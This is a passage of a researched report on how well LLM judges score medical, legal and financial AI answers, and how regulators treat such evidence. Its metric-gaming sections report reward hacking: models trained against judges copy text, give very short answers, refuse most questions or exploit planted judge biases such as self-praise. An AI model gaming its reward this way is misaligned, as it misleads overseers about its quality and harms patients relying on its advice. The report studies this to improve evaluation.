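*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes how Diekmann and colleagues tested five open-weight judges, all from 2024 or earlier, on 35 answers to patients' questions. The answers sounded plausible but contradicted medical consensus. The judges flagged almost all of them, and the only failure involved a subtle error about how Kyasanur Forest disease spreads.

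The same study had three experts rate 1,080 ordinary AI answers. On average, the judges matched the experts' ratings 95% of the time for inappropriate or incorrect content, but only 68% for missing content and 70% for the extent of possible harm. One judge matched them only 13% of the time for missing content. The 95% is less impressive than it looks because serious problems were rare. The judges' results on the planted errors are better evidence that they recognised false medical claims.

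The table lists these results alongside those of Shawon and colleagues and of Fox and colleagues, who compared clinical notes with and without an error. The measures differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Planted error | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 plausible answers that contradict medical consensus | Five open-weight models | Flagged almost all |
| 292 medical concepts replaced with similar ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed with annotators on about 78% |
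| Added or altered content in a clinical note | A GPT-family model | Scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs |
| A fact removed from a clinical note | The same model | Scored the faulty note lower in 50% to 63% of pairs |

Judges were best at catching statements that are false for everyone and worst at noticing when a needed fact was missing. A judge could therefore catch all 35 false answers and still pass the original warfarin reply.

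In law, *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, tests its three judges with complete answers instead of single planted errors. For each case, the judges also grade the official solution, the solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts. These controls show whether a judge uses its scale sensibly. But an answer to the wrong case is much easier to catch than a mostly correct answer that relies on a repealed section.

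### Would stronger judges help?

Stronger models should miss fewer errors through lack of knowledge. Current leading models can recognize that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, so one would probably judge the reply unsafe for this patient if a developer prompted it to check. But a faithfulness prompt doesn't cover safety, and even a judge with a broader prompt can't detect a danger if the patient never mentioned warfarin and no record is available.

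The best model for one judging task may not be the best for another. In *MedKIT* (2026), two clinicians and several judges scored the same 100 answers. The table gives each judge's correlation with the clinicians' average score.

| Rater | Structured task | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| The two clinicians, with each other | 0.76 | 0.62 |

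The small Claude model was almost as good as the large one on the structured task but much worse on the open-ended task, which is closer to giving advice. GPT-4o did better than both there. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better. The result still suggests that a developer should test a judge on the kind of answer it will score rather than choose it by its general reputation.

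### Would a panel of judges help?

A panel of models can reduce the influence of one model's quirks, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using models from several families when no human ratings are available. Genovese and colleagues cite an early success on trivia questions, where a panel of smaller models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.906, compared with 0.841 for GPT-4 alone.

However, voting helps only if each judge is right more often than wrong and the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each catch 40% of omissions, about the rate of the two yes-or-no designs that Fox and colleagues tested for completeness. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote catches

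3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

so the panel is worse than one judge. Flagging a note whenever any judge objects would catch 78% of omissions. But if each judge also flags 32% of clean notes, as in that test, the panel would flag 69% of them. In practice, judges often share mistakes, so voting would change less. If all three have the same ibuprofen leaflet and the same faithfulness prompt, all three should pass the warfarin reply.

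Results from professional tasks are mixed. In *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exam questions with reference answers, three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. A panel of models came closer to the average of any two experts than the third expert did. But the experts differed by almost two points on average, so the standard wasn't very demanding. A panel's average is also steadier than one person's score.

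In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes reports on rare diseases, a panel of judges scored within two points of clinicians on omissions in 26 of 30 assessments, and on factual accuracy in 23. This is only weak evidence that a panel can assess omissions well, because a panel that rated every report two points higher than the clinicians would still count as agreeing perfectly. Other medical studies found no clear benefit from using several judges. Voting didn't reliably help in the German audit, and in the study by Croxford and colleagues, groups of models that discussed their ratings agreed with doctors less closely than the best single judge did.

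### Would retrieval help?

The evidence for retrieval is stronger when the task is to check statements. VeriFact, described by Genovese and colleagues, splits an account of a hospital stay into statements and searches the patient's record for evidence on each. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from the records of 100 patients. VeriFact's best version agreed with them on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of shorter claims, and it did better when it retrieved more facts.

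VeriFact also marked some statements by doctors as unsupported because the record didn't contain what the doctors knew. The pharmacist's answer is penalized for outside knowledge in the same way. Like a high faithfulness score, a high VeriFact score doesn't show that the text is complete.

The judge may need little retrieved material if it is relevant. Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of its recall. Mixing the true source with ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

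It is still unclear how much retrieval helps judges in healthcare overall. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies, of which 18 combined several judgements and only six gave the judge retrieved evidence. They know of no large study that compares these designs on the same clinical tasks.

To catch the error in the warfarin reply, the judge would also have to search for interactions between ibuprofen and every medicine the patient takes. If it only looked up what the reply says, it would find that the ibuprofen doses are correct and miss the interaction with warfarin, which the reply never mentions.

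## How scores rise without better advice

Because judges miss some kinds of error, a score can rise while the advice stays the same or gets worse. *Metric gaming* means raising a score, on purpose or through selection, without improving the advice. A developer can do this without intending to deceive anyone, by testing many versions and reporting the best, favouring behaviour that the formula rewards, or training the assistant to score well with a judge.

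### Reporting the best of many versions

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for an assistant and has a judge pass or fail its answers to 225 questions under each prompt. All 20 versions are equally good and would pass 90% of the time over an unlimited supply of questions. With only 225 questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 225) = 0.02. If the errors are independent, the expected score of the best version is

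0.90 + 1.87 × 0.02 = 0.94

The 1.87 is the average value of the highest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution. If a hospital's pass mark were 0.93, a single version would have about a 7% chance of reaching it, but the best of the 20 would have about a 75% chance.

Developers usually test every version on the same questions, so an easy set raises all the scores together, which makes the winner's advantage smaller. If the versions share half of their error variance, the expected top score is about 0.93.

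Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite only if it scored better on a small test. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used to choose them. With 16 questions in the small test, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The tasks had known answers, so mistakes by a judge can't explain the gap.

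The remedy is to score the chosen version again on new questions. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias in the reported improvement, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend freezing the shortlist of versions before this final test. In their experiments with exam questions, reporting the chosen version's original score instead could change whether a tuned prompt appeared better than the default.

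A developer who can submit many versions of a model can get a higher top score by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that this bias comes from sampling noise, so keeping the test questions secret doesn't remove it. They estimate that luck inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 public benchmarks.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions there before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies do this and disclose only their best result. Singh and colleagues want it to publish every result and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Several of them work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but publishing every result would also help a hospital, which can't adjust for a vendor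 picking its best score unless it knows how many versions the vendor tried.

Some systems make this kind of selection for every question by having a judge choose among several draft answers. A judge that looks good overall may be poor at this. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), one judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, but using it to pick the best of four answers achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. A judge can get a high overall correlation by giving higher scores to answers to easier questions, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question.

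The same problem can arise when a judge guides revisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) took computer-read tables, including 476 from a financial dataset, and revised them eight times using a judge's feedback. Some revisions were better than the originals, but the judge failed to pick them out.

### Answers that the formula rewards

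A developer who compares prompts by faithfulness may choose the less safe one. Suppose that with the first prompt, the assistant gives the three supported statements about ibuprofen doses and adds a warning to ask a doctor because of the warfarin. The leaflet doesn't support the warning, so the reply scores 3/4 = 0.75. A second prompt limits the assistant to statements its source supports. The assistant then leaves out the warning, and the score rises to 1.0.

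Copying also raises the score. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, examined a model's answers to general-knowledge questions. An automated checker found the sentences that the model wrote itself unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied from the source. If the source supports a share s_c of copied sentences and s_a of the assistant's own, and the assistant copies a share ρ of its sentences, then

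Faithfulness = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

For example, if s_c is 0.98 and s_a is 0.90, increasing the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% raises faithfulness from 0.932 to 0.956, even though the assistant's own sentences are no more reliable than before. Copying helps a lawyer who wants the exact words of a statute, but not a patient whose question the leaflet doesn't answer.

An assistant can also score well by saying little. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, had models explain strategy decisions in Formula 1 races. The timing data provide a complete list of the relevant facts, which is rarely available for medical advice. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, 89%, but mentioned only 46% of the relevant facts. It came last on a score that combined the two, though only by 0.01. In English, it mentioned 84% of the facts and came first on the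 combined score, so the ranking depended on the language. When models were told to include every fact, average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

Finally, an assistant can score higher by declining hard questions. Suppose its answers average 0.98 for faithfulness on 60 easy questions and 0.80 on 40 hard ones, for an overall average of 0.91. If it declines the hard questions and the developer leaves refusals out of the average, the score rises to 0.98.

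To counter high scores earned by refusing questions, *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, and reports how many questions the assistant answered. An assistant that refuses everything therefore scores 0. A hospital might want a larger penalty for dangerous answers, since under this rule one correct answer cancels out one wrong dose.

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of answers based on long documents, handles evasive answers differently. Its documents include medical, legal and financial ones (*Thomson*, 2026). Judges first decide whether the source supports everything in the answer that needs support. The benchmark then counts a supported answer as inaccurate if it doesn't properly address the request (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). This second step catches empty replies, but probably not the original warfarin reply.

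### Training against a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, training can exploit weaknesses in the score that the developer never noticed.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way, using a faithfulness score as the reward. The table shows the results on general-knowledge questions, with and without a penalty for copying.

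| Training | Faithfulness | Text copied from source | Average words | Refusals | Match with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Rewarding faithfulness | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| The same, with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The trained model's faithfulness score rose by almost 12 points because the model copied more and wrote very little. A penalty stopped the copying, but the model then refused most questions.

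A better reward can improve the answers. Pham and colleagues trained models with a reward that counted only supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that did more than repeat the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, human annotators found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% before this training to 24.8% after it. But the method also made models refuse less often, even when the source had no answer, which would be a serious fault in an assistant for patients.

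Experiments with medical rubrics show a similar problem. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the rubric criteria an answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with such a reward. It then used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, to score the answers both on the detailed kind of criteria used in training and on criteria that practising physicians had written and the training never used.

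| Training | Detailed criteria | Held-out physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a score is the sum of separate criteria, minor advice can make up for a missing decision. A reminder to drink water can add as many points as correctly sending a patient to hospital, and it is much easier to write. One answer didn't say to call 911 until more than 2,000 characters in. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming another relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

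Grouping the criteria helped, but every version trained with a rubric reward still scored lower than the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. The researchers note that the untrained model's cautious answers missed most of the detailed criteria, so its high score doesn't make it a good medical assistant. A language model applied both sets of criteria, and no clinicians rated the answers.

One countermeasure is to score the answers with a judge that the developer didn't use in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three such judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When they trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge from 2024, the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge but rejected by all three outside judges rose from 39% to 65% during training. When they trained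 with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

But a second judge using the same rubric can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. The three outside judges preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% depended on verified correctness or on leaving out something undesirable.

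In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in a judge to study how models learn to exploit them during training. In one experiment, the judge gave extra credit to medical answers that contained self-praise. The trained model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the planted bias raised it to 47.4. The model didn't learn to exploit every weakness, and a planted preference for a particular format had no such effect in the medical test.

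Some improvements remain when a different model judges the answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports similar gains on HealthBench whether GPT-4.1 or o3 scored the answers. But both judges come from OpenAI and used the same rubric, so they may miss the same errors.

Experts should therefore read some of the highest-scoring answers as well as a random sample. Developers naturally look for problems among low-scoring answers, but answers that successfully exploit the metric get high scores. A clinician would quickly notice if the advice to call 911 appeared only halfway down a long reply.

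### Testing judges on investment rationales

An adviser's recommendation may take years to prove right or wrong, so a bank might want to use a judge's score in the meantime. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) proposes checks for deciding whether such scores are reliable enough to publish.

Four models made simulated cryptocurrency trades and wrote 1,000 rationales for their decisions. Three of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated every rationale, including their own, from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as how well it handled risk and limits on trading.

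The main check is the average weighted kappa between pairs of judges, which gives partial credit for near misses. Chang and colleagues set the thresholds before scoring:

- **0.4 or more:** the ranking or rating can be published.
- **From 0.2 to below 0.4:** only the disagreement between judges can be reported.
- **Below 0.2:** no ranking can be published.

Even above 0.4, the protocol withholds the order of two systems if it depends on which judges take part.

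Overall kappa was 0.72, and Claude ranked first even without its own ratings. But the order of the other three models changed when Claude was removed as a judge, so they were left unranked under the protocol. Agreement on awareness of trading limits was only 0.20, too low to publish a result for that quality.

The protocol also tested whether writing style affects scores, by adding 50 long, confident rationales that were wrong and 50 correct ones of no more than 60 words. The ordinary rationales averaged 4.35, the wrong ones 1.44 and the short correct ones 1.54. The wrong rationales therefore scored low despite their length and confidence, but the judges scored the short correct ones almost as low.

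Chang and colleagues conclude that the judges penalise brevity. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because 84% of Gemini's ordinary rationales were also under 60 words, yet Gemini's average score was almost the same as GPT-5.5's. The short test rationales may have lacked something else that the rubric rewards.

None of the test rationales was written specifically to imitate the rubric, so the closest evidence comes from a change to the rubric's wording on trading limits. Under the original wording, a rationale could earn credit by discussing limits in general terms, while the new wording required calculations showing that the trade stayed within them. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 rationales, Claude fell from first to second on this quality, behind Qwen3. This suggests that vague criteria reward writing that sounds careful, although the rescoring used only one judge.

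No finance professionals rated the rationales, although an expert can check whether a trade exceeds a client's limits. Agreement between three judges doesn't establish whether it does. Chang and colleagues argue, correctly, that experts don't know the future returns either, but this check doesn't require knowing them.

### When the vendor sets the test

A vendor selling an assistant often chooses the questions, the judge, the prompt and the pass mark. Each choice can favour the product, even if the vendor reports every result accurately.

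The vendor may choose questions that its documents answer well. A hospital can guard against this by writing its own test questions, keeping them hidden and limiting the number of versions the vendor can submit.

Whether an answer counts as grounded also depends on the vendor's definition. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, distinguishes an answer that matches the retrieved documents from one that correctly cites the governing law. The reply to the landlord in Cardiff is grounded only in the first sense, but a vendor could still truthfully advertise it as grounded.

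Changing the judge model or its prompt can change scores substantially. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether 600 answers were accurate. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. The judges' accuracy usually changed little, so a vendor could pick a lenient judge and still defend it as accurate.

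Buyers should ask for the exact judge version and prompt, and keep both fixed while comparing assistants. FACTS Grounding changed its judges and prompt between its first and second versions, so a higher score on the second wouldn't by itself show that an assistant had improved. If a judge has to change, the vendor can rescore old answers with the new judge.

A frozen judge makes comparisons fair, but it lets developers tune their models to it, so the buyer still needs a second judge that the vendor hasn't used. People can also manipulate judges deliberately, and *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that even judges with stable verdicts can be vulnerable to this.

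Vendors can also try different settings until they get the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the same problem in research by proposing that researchers commit to their method in advance and repeat the analysis on the next eligible model released. A vendor could similarly publish its prompt and pass mark, then use a judge released afterwards. If the vendor sets the pass mark at 0.85 only after its assistant has scored 0.87, the buyer learns nothing more from the pass than from the score.

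## What regulators and professional bodies accept as evidence

In late 2026, the law mostly assigns responsibility rather than offering a better test to buyers who doubt a vendor's. Manufacturers of medical devices must prove them safe for a stated purpose, financial firms must be able to show that their advice suits the client, and lawyers are responsible for whatever they send out. None of the main rules in these fields treats a judge model's score as sufficient evidence, and many assistants are not covered by the rules at all.

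### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals
- work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines
- support a health professional's decisions about a patient
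- let that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains when software for doctors is exempt from FDA review. An assistant that shows doctors the guideline passages behind each answer may be exempt, because the exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the answer, not on a faithfulness score. Software for patients isn't exempt, so a product marketed to tell people on warfarin how to treat their back pain would normally count as a medical device.

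For a new type of device, FDA regulations require the manufacturer to supply "valid scientific evidence", such as controlled studies or well-documented case histories, from which qualified experts can fairly conclude that the device is safe and effective. For many devices, the manufacturer only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they established the correct answers for their tests and to report results for different groups of patients.

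These rules do not exclude a judge's scores as supporting evidence. But a manufacturer relying on them would have to persuade the FDA's reviewers that the judge's verdicts were a sound substitute for correct answers, and most of the agreement studies leave that in doubt.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

States decide who may prescribe medicines, and Utah has begun to let AI prescribe them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an assistant from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

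Human supervision loosens in stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The evidence comes from physicians who review real prescriptions, and early patients have a safeguard while that evidence accumulates. But reviewing 100 prescriptions can't rule out uncommon harm. Even if physicians found no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous prescriptions could still be about 3%. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams but would not be for warfarin.

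### Medical software in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The manufacturer must then submit its evidence to an independent assessor called a notified body. EU guidance on medical software divides the clinical evidence into three parts:

- **Valid clinical association:** the kind of output the software produces corresponds to a real clinical condition or need.
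- **Technical performance:** the software processes its inputs accurately and reliably.
- **Clinical performance:** the output is clinically relevant for the intended patients when people use the software as intended.

A faithfulness score could contribute to the second part but says almost nothing about the third.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that a notified body must assess. Developers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The Act doesn't specify which metric, so a developer could report a faithfulness score if it suited the system's purpose.

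These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to 2 August 2028 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on that date in May 2026. But since 2 August 2026, developers of assistants in all three fields have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

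### The UK's AI Airlock and TORTUS

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has examined LLM judges more directly. Its AI Airlock is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies test products alongside the regulator to find out where current rules work badly. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock*, 11 innovators have taken part in two phases, and a third phase opened in October 2026. The published reports are not formal guidance, so a good result in the Airlock is not an approval.

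One participant, TORTUS, listens to a consultation and drafts a clinical note, which the clinician must review. Its developer, TORTUS AI, describes the tests in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The company wanted to know how often the product goes beyond writing notes and influences clinical decisions, and whether two safeguards prevent this. The first, the Shell, compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported content. The second, the Context Guardrail, screens any text the clinician types in and is meant to block instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request to suggest a diagnosis.

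TORTUS AI used two measures. The first, *precision*, is the share of passages in a note that the transcript or the clinician's typed text supports, which makes it a faithfulness score. For the second, GPT-5.2 judged whether each unsupported passage could change a diagnosis, change a prescription, or affect any other clinical decision. If it found even one such passage, the whole note counted as containing out-of-scope content.

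The company first tested the safeguards on simulated consultations, with a misleading or risky instruction planted in each one. It then ran real consultations through the system without affecting the notes that clinicians received. The table shows the results from real use.

| Safeguards switched on | Precision | Notes with out-of-scope content |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.970 | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 0.971 | 30% |
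| Shell only | 0.990 | 17% |
| Both | 0.989 | 20% |

The Shell clearly helped. In the simulation, the Context Guardrail on its own cut the share of notes with out-of-scope content from 56% to 42%, but in real use it had no statistically significant effect on either measure. TORTUS AI attributes this to real users rarely trying to manipulate the system, which left the guardrail little to block. It may still be worth having against deliberate misuse, but its everyday value was far lower than the simulation suggested.

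A precision of 0.989 sounds hard to reconcile with problems in a fifth of notes, but the two figures are compatible. Suppose a note has 20 passages and each has a 1.1% chance of being unsupported. If the errors are independent, the share of notes with at least one is

1 − 0.989²⁰ = 20%

A hospital that saw only the precision score would probably not guess that one note in five needed correcting.

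The judge seems to have counted nearly every unsupported passage as out of scope. With neither safeguard on, about 3.0% of passages were unsupported and about 2.9% were out of scope, though the two averages come from different samples. The third question is broad enough to explain this overlap. In one example, the note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had never given. This is a real error but not a diagnosis, so the 39% doesn't show that TORTUS added its own medical judgement to four notes out of ten.

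Clinicians didn't check the judge's verdicts on these notes either, because the background system was designed so that nobody stored or saw the clinical data. The company had considered testing for omissions, but it narrowed the study and reported only precision, which doesn't detect them.

TORTUS AI ran all the tests and analysis itself and sells the Shell, the safeguard that did best, so the Shell's results warrant some caution. The guardrail's failure is more credible because the company had nothing to gain from reporting it.

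The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) draws two main lessons from the case. Manufacturers who rely on simulated attacks may prepare for conditions that rarely occur and miss the variety of ordinary use. A high precision score can also weaken a safeguard, because clinicians who come to trust the notes may read them less carefully. Some of the agency's expert advisers wanted fewer than one error in 100 from automated transcription, though clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee this themselves. Participants preferred a measure that combined the frequency and severity of errors.

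### Judges in other Airlock cases

The MHRA concluded from another case that evaluation by an LLM judge is "insufficient as a sole assurance mechanism". The case involved Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays. NHS England wanted to use automated scores to decide whether it could safely update the tool, for example by switching to a newer language model.

The scores did detect some changes. When the team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.6, completeness rose and readability fell. But the judge was unreliable on completeness, the quality that matters most for omissions. When the team ran the same set of notes through the summariser and the judge 500 times, the completeness scores varied widely, while the groundedness score stayed at 1.0. Some of that variation may have come from the summaries, since the tool wrote new ones each time. The team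 had also not calibrated the judge against clinicians.

In another test, the team added an invented disease to the notes halfway through a four-week period to see whether the scores would reveal the change. They did not, because the summariser could infer roughly what the disease was from the surrounding text, and the judge had no more information about it than the summariser did. The completeness score fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context. NHS England concluded that monitoring the incoming notes and collecting quick feedback from users would be better ways to detect such changes.

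The team also tried a coverage score that is partly reference-based, because clinicians helped write its 49 questions. All these tests used synthetic notes, so they don't show how the tool performs with real patients.

In a third case, from the pilot phase, Philips had an LLM judge score the "impression" section of radiology reports, which sums up the findings. Two radiologists reviewed its scores for 70 impressions. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), they agreed with 84% of the scores for clarity but only 65% of those for completeness. The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as recommending surgery, which the radiologists thought went beyond a radiologist's role. The agency warned of "circularity", meaning that one model may reinforce another's errors instead of catching them, and called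 for more research before it decides when such evidence is acceptable.

### How SmartGuideline was tested

SmartGuideline, another pilot product, answers clinicians' questions from NICE guidelines and a national drug reference. Its headline result was no hallucinations in 436 answers. According to MHRA, people evaluated these answers by hand rather than with an automated judge, along with 436 answers from GPT-4o without the guidelines. The UK doctors who asked the questions did not know which system they were using.

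| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers evaluated | 436 | 436 |
| Answers with hallucinations | 0 | 23 |
| Omissions | 5 | 3 |

This is much stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, but the omission figures are easy to misread. The study counted an omission only when the system gave no answer or said it lacked information it had. The developers rated these failures as low risk because a blank reply gives a doctor nothing to act on. An answer that gave the ibuprofen dose but left out the warfarin warning would not have counted as an omission. The comparison with GPT-4o is also dated, and it doesn't show whether SmartGuideline is safer than a current model with access to the same guidelines.

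Strict safety rules limited what an earlier version could answer. It produced no hallucinations in 413 answers but failed to answer 8.5% of the time, often because it didn't recognise a differently worded question. Anyone comparing the two versions on hallucinations alone would have missed the improvement.

### Model risk at banks

For 15 years, the main US guidance on testing banks' models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued in 2011. It asked banks to have people independent of the developers check whether a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. An automated judge's score could have contributed to the monitoring but could not have replaced the independent review.

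In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. The guidance that bankers are most likely to cite therefore no longer sets a standard for assistants built on large language models. A US bank that builds one has to choose its own controls under its general duty to manage risk. Many banks will probably keep using the old principles, and the bank pipeline that De Jesus describes already leaves independent validation to people.

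The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles, which took effect in 2024, define a model broadly enough to include systems with qualitative outputs, such as text. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks must identify their models, rank them by risk and have them independently validated. The principles don't mention LLM judges, so a bank could use one, but it would arguably also have to treat the judge as a model and validate it separately.

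### Suitable financial advice

Rules on advice concern the client's circumstances rather than the model. In the UK, a firm that makes a personal recommendation about investments must find out about the client's objectives, finances, ability to bear losses, and knowledge and experience. It must also be able to show that the recommendation is suitable. The firm keeps this responsibility when it uses an automated system.

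For the client with £20,000 to invest, the firm would need a record that it asked about debts and when the client will need the money. A relevancy score of 0.95 for the reply would not replace that record. An automated judge could usefully check thousands of records for missing information, but the firm would still have to prove that the advice was suitable.

Since April 2026, UK firms with the right permission have also been able to offer *targeted support*, which means suggesting products to groups of people in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person. This suits automation better because the firm defines the groups and suggestions in advance, and experts can examine them. The firm must still design the suggestions to leave people in each group better off. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it doesn't plan separate rules for AI and will apply its existing ones.

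In the US, a broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must reasonably believe that it is in the customer's best interest, given their circumstances. Investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to understand each client's objectives. In 2024 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Neither the broker rules nor the adviser rules give an automated judge's score any special status.

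A firm can still be penalized for how it advertises a score. US investment advisers must be able to substantiate factual claims in their advertising. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misleading claims about their use of AI. A faithfulness score of 0.98 wouldn't substantiate an adviser's claim to give "98% accurate advice".

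### Lawyers' duties

Legal regulators mostly hold lawyers responsible for how they use an assistant. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing professional duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, protect clients' confidential information, avoid misleading courts and supervise how their staff use the tool. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

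How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, for example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if they have already read a smaller set, compared it with the AI's summaries and found the summaries accurate.

The opinion comes close to accepting a test result as evidence, but the test is a lawyer's own comparison of summaries and originals. A vendor's score for its summaries wouldn't qualify, though it might help a lawyer decide which summaries to read first. The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts are enough or what error rate is acceptable, and results from short, standard contracts would be weak evidence of accuracy on long, unusual ones.

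Courts have been stricter about legal research. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 case about citations to judgments that don't exist, the High Court in London said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. A lawyer advising a landlord in Cardiff, for example, would need to check the current Welsh legislation, not an outdated guide.

At least one regulator has authorised a law firm that delivers its services through AI. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales approved Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator first sought assurances about quality checks, confidentiality, conflicts of interest and hallucinations. The system can't suggest case law, and it needs the client's approval for every step. Solicitors remain accountable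 for everything it produces.

The authorisation therefore depends on a narrow task, a restricted design and people who can lose their licence. The regulator didn't publish a pass mark for accuracy, so other developers can learn little from the case about what test results would be good enough.

### Products outside the rules

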